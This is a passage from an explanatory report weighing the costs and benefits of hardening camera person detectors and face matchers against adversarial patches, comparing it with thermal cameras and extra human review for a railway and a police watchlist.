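| YOLOv3 trained on strong EBAD, same attack | 7.1 | 47.9 | 12.9% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet averages, faint noise | 8.5 | 46.7 | 15.4% | 1.8% |
| Re-identification on MSMT17, faint noise | 26.8 | 26.5 | 50.3% | 9.2% |

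The ImageNet row is based on the assumption that an ordinary model misclassifies every attacked image. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested did so under a larger attack budget.

In a crowd of 20,000, two percent means 400 people wearing adversarial patterns. If only one person wears one, PBCAT breaks even when missing that person is about 400 times as bad as an ordinary miss, or about 3,600 times as bad using the ImageNet figures. A railway might consider it 400 times as bad to miss someone placing an object on the tracks, but a shop counting its customers would not give one missed person that much weight.

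For misses in a watchlist search, the share should be calculated among the people on the watchlist who pass, not among everyone who passes. If a crowd of 20,000 includes ten wanted people and one of them wears something designed to defeat the system, the share is 10%, not 0.005%. Wanted people also have the strongest reason to try to evade the system. The case for hardening a watchlist search is therefore stronger than the crowd-wide figure suggests, provided that the force has measured c and g for its own face matcher.

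The formula is only a rough guide, partly because AP50 is not the chance of detecting a person. A loss of 0.8 points could mean no extra misses at the threshold a site uses, or several per 100 people. Before deciding, the site should replace c and g with differences in its own miss rate and do a separate calculation for false alerts, which the formula leaves out.

Small changes in c also have a large effect on the break-even share. If PBCAT's true clean loss were 2 points instead of 0.8, it would rise from 2% to nearly 5%. On the synthetic street scenes, PBCAT's clean score rose by six points, so the hardened detector would be the better choice there even without attacks.

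Once attackers know that a detector resists one pattern, they will look for another, and the gain g may shrink. PBCAT gained only about four points against patches on the FCOS detector. With a clean loss of 0.8 points, a gain that small would raise the break-even share to 16%. The share q may change too, because a known defence may deter casual attackers and a well-publicised weakness may attract them. A site should therefore repeat the calculation whenever it finds a new attack.

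### Paying for training and tests

Training is often the smallest expense. This example assumes a railway with 20 cameras, where an hour on a graphics processor costs £2, an hour of staff time £30 and an hour of a security specialist's time £100. One PBCAT run takes 44 hours on eight processors, which costs £704. Ten runs to find good settings cost about £7,000.

Testing costs far more than training. An independent team charges £30,000 to spend 300 hours attacking the model. A physical trial of 600 walks, at six minutes each with two people present, adds £3,600. The first year's total is about £41,000. A later update needs perhaps one training run but the same tests, so it still costs about £34,000. A railway that wants a new version every quarter has to pay for those tests each time or skip some.

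Hardening a network doesn't make it slower to run, but a supplier may need a larger network to get good results, which increases the computing needed for every frame. The supplier can avoid some of that extra computing by training a smaller network for longer. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the best size for a given training budget can perform as well with about 10% more training. They also beat the previous record for robustness with a model that needed 70% less computing to run. Longer training is worthwhile for a detector that must run inside a camera for years.

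Extra false alerts can cost more than the computing. If the hardened detector mistakes a poster for a person once a month, and each mistake causes £1,000 in train delays, these false alerts add £12,000 a year.

The imaginary police force scans 2.88 million faces a year. If hardening made its matcher less precise and raised the false alert rate from 1 in 5,700 to the limit of 1 in 2,500, the force would have about 650 more false alerts a year. Each would take two officers ten minutes, for a total of about 216 officer-hours, or £6,500, not counting the harm to the people wrongly flagged.

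The railway could spend its money in other ways. The table is based on the same wages and the assumption that a thermal camera costs £5,000 to install and lasts five years.

| Measure for 20 cameras | Yearly cost | Effect on someone in an adversarial outfit |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened detector, first year | £41,000, plus any extra false alerts | Detector finds the person more often, but still misses some |
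| Thermal camera at each site, with staff checking 20 disagreements a day | £27,300 | Staff see the person if the thermal camera does |
| Checking 90 random clips a day instead of ten | £14,600 | Almost none |
| One person watching the screens at all times | £263,000 | Depends on attention to 20 screens at once |

Checking more random clips takes little effort and makes monitoring faster, but it does not defend against attacks. The cameras produce 172,800 ten-second clips a day, and the chance that staff check any particular one is about 1 in 1,900. Human checking works much better when staff know where to look, for example because two sensors disagree.

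For this railway, thermal cameras are the better first purchase. A pattern printed in visible colours should have little effect on a heat image, although an attacker who knew about the thermal camera could try to fool it too. Thermal cameras also help when the video camera has glare or a dirty lens, whereas hardening against patches may not.

Thermal cameras and the checks they require cost about £1,365 per site each year, so the hardened detector becomes cheaper above about 30 sites, as long as one set of tests covers them all. If a supplier sells the same hardened model to 50 railways, each railway's share of the training and specialist testing is about £740, and each also pays £3,600 for its own physical trial.

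A police force searching a watchlist has fewer alternatives. A thermal camera can find a person, but its images are hard to match with ordinary photographs, and operators see only the people who set off an alert. The force could add a second ordinary camera at a different angle, since an accessory that spoils one view of a face may leave another usable. This would also catch some people who were looking away from the first camera. But every extra view adds another chance of a false match, so the force would have to measure its false alert rate again with both cameras running.
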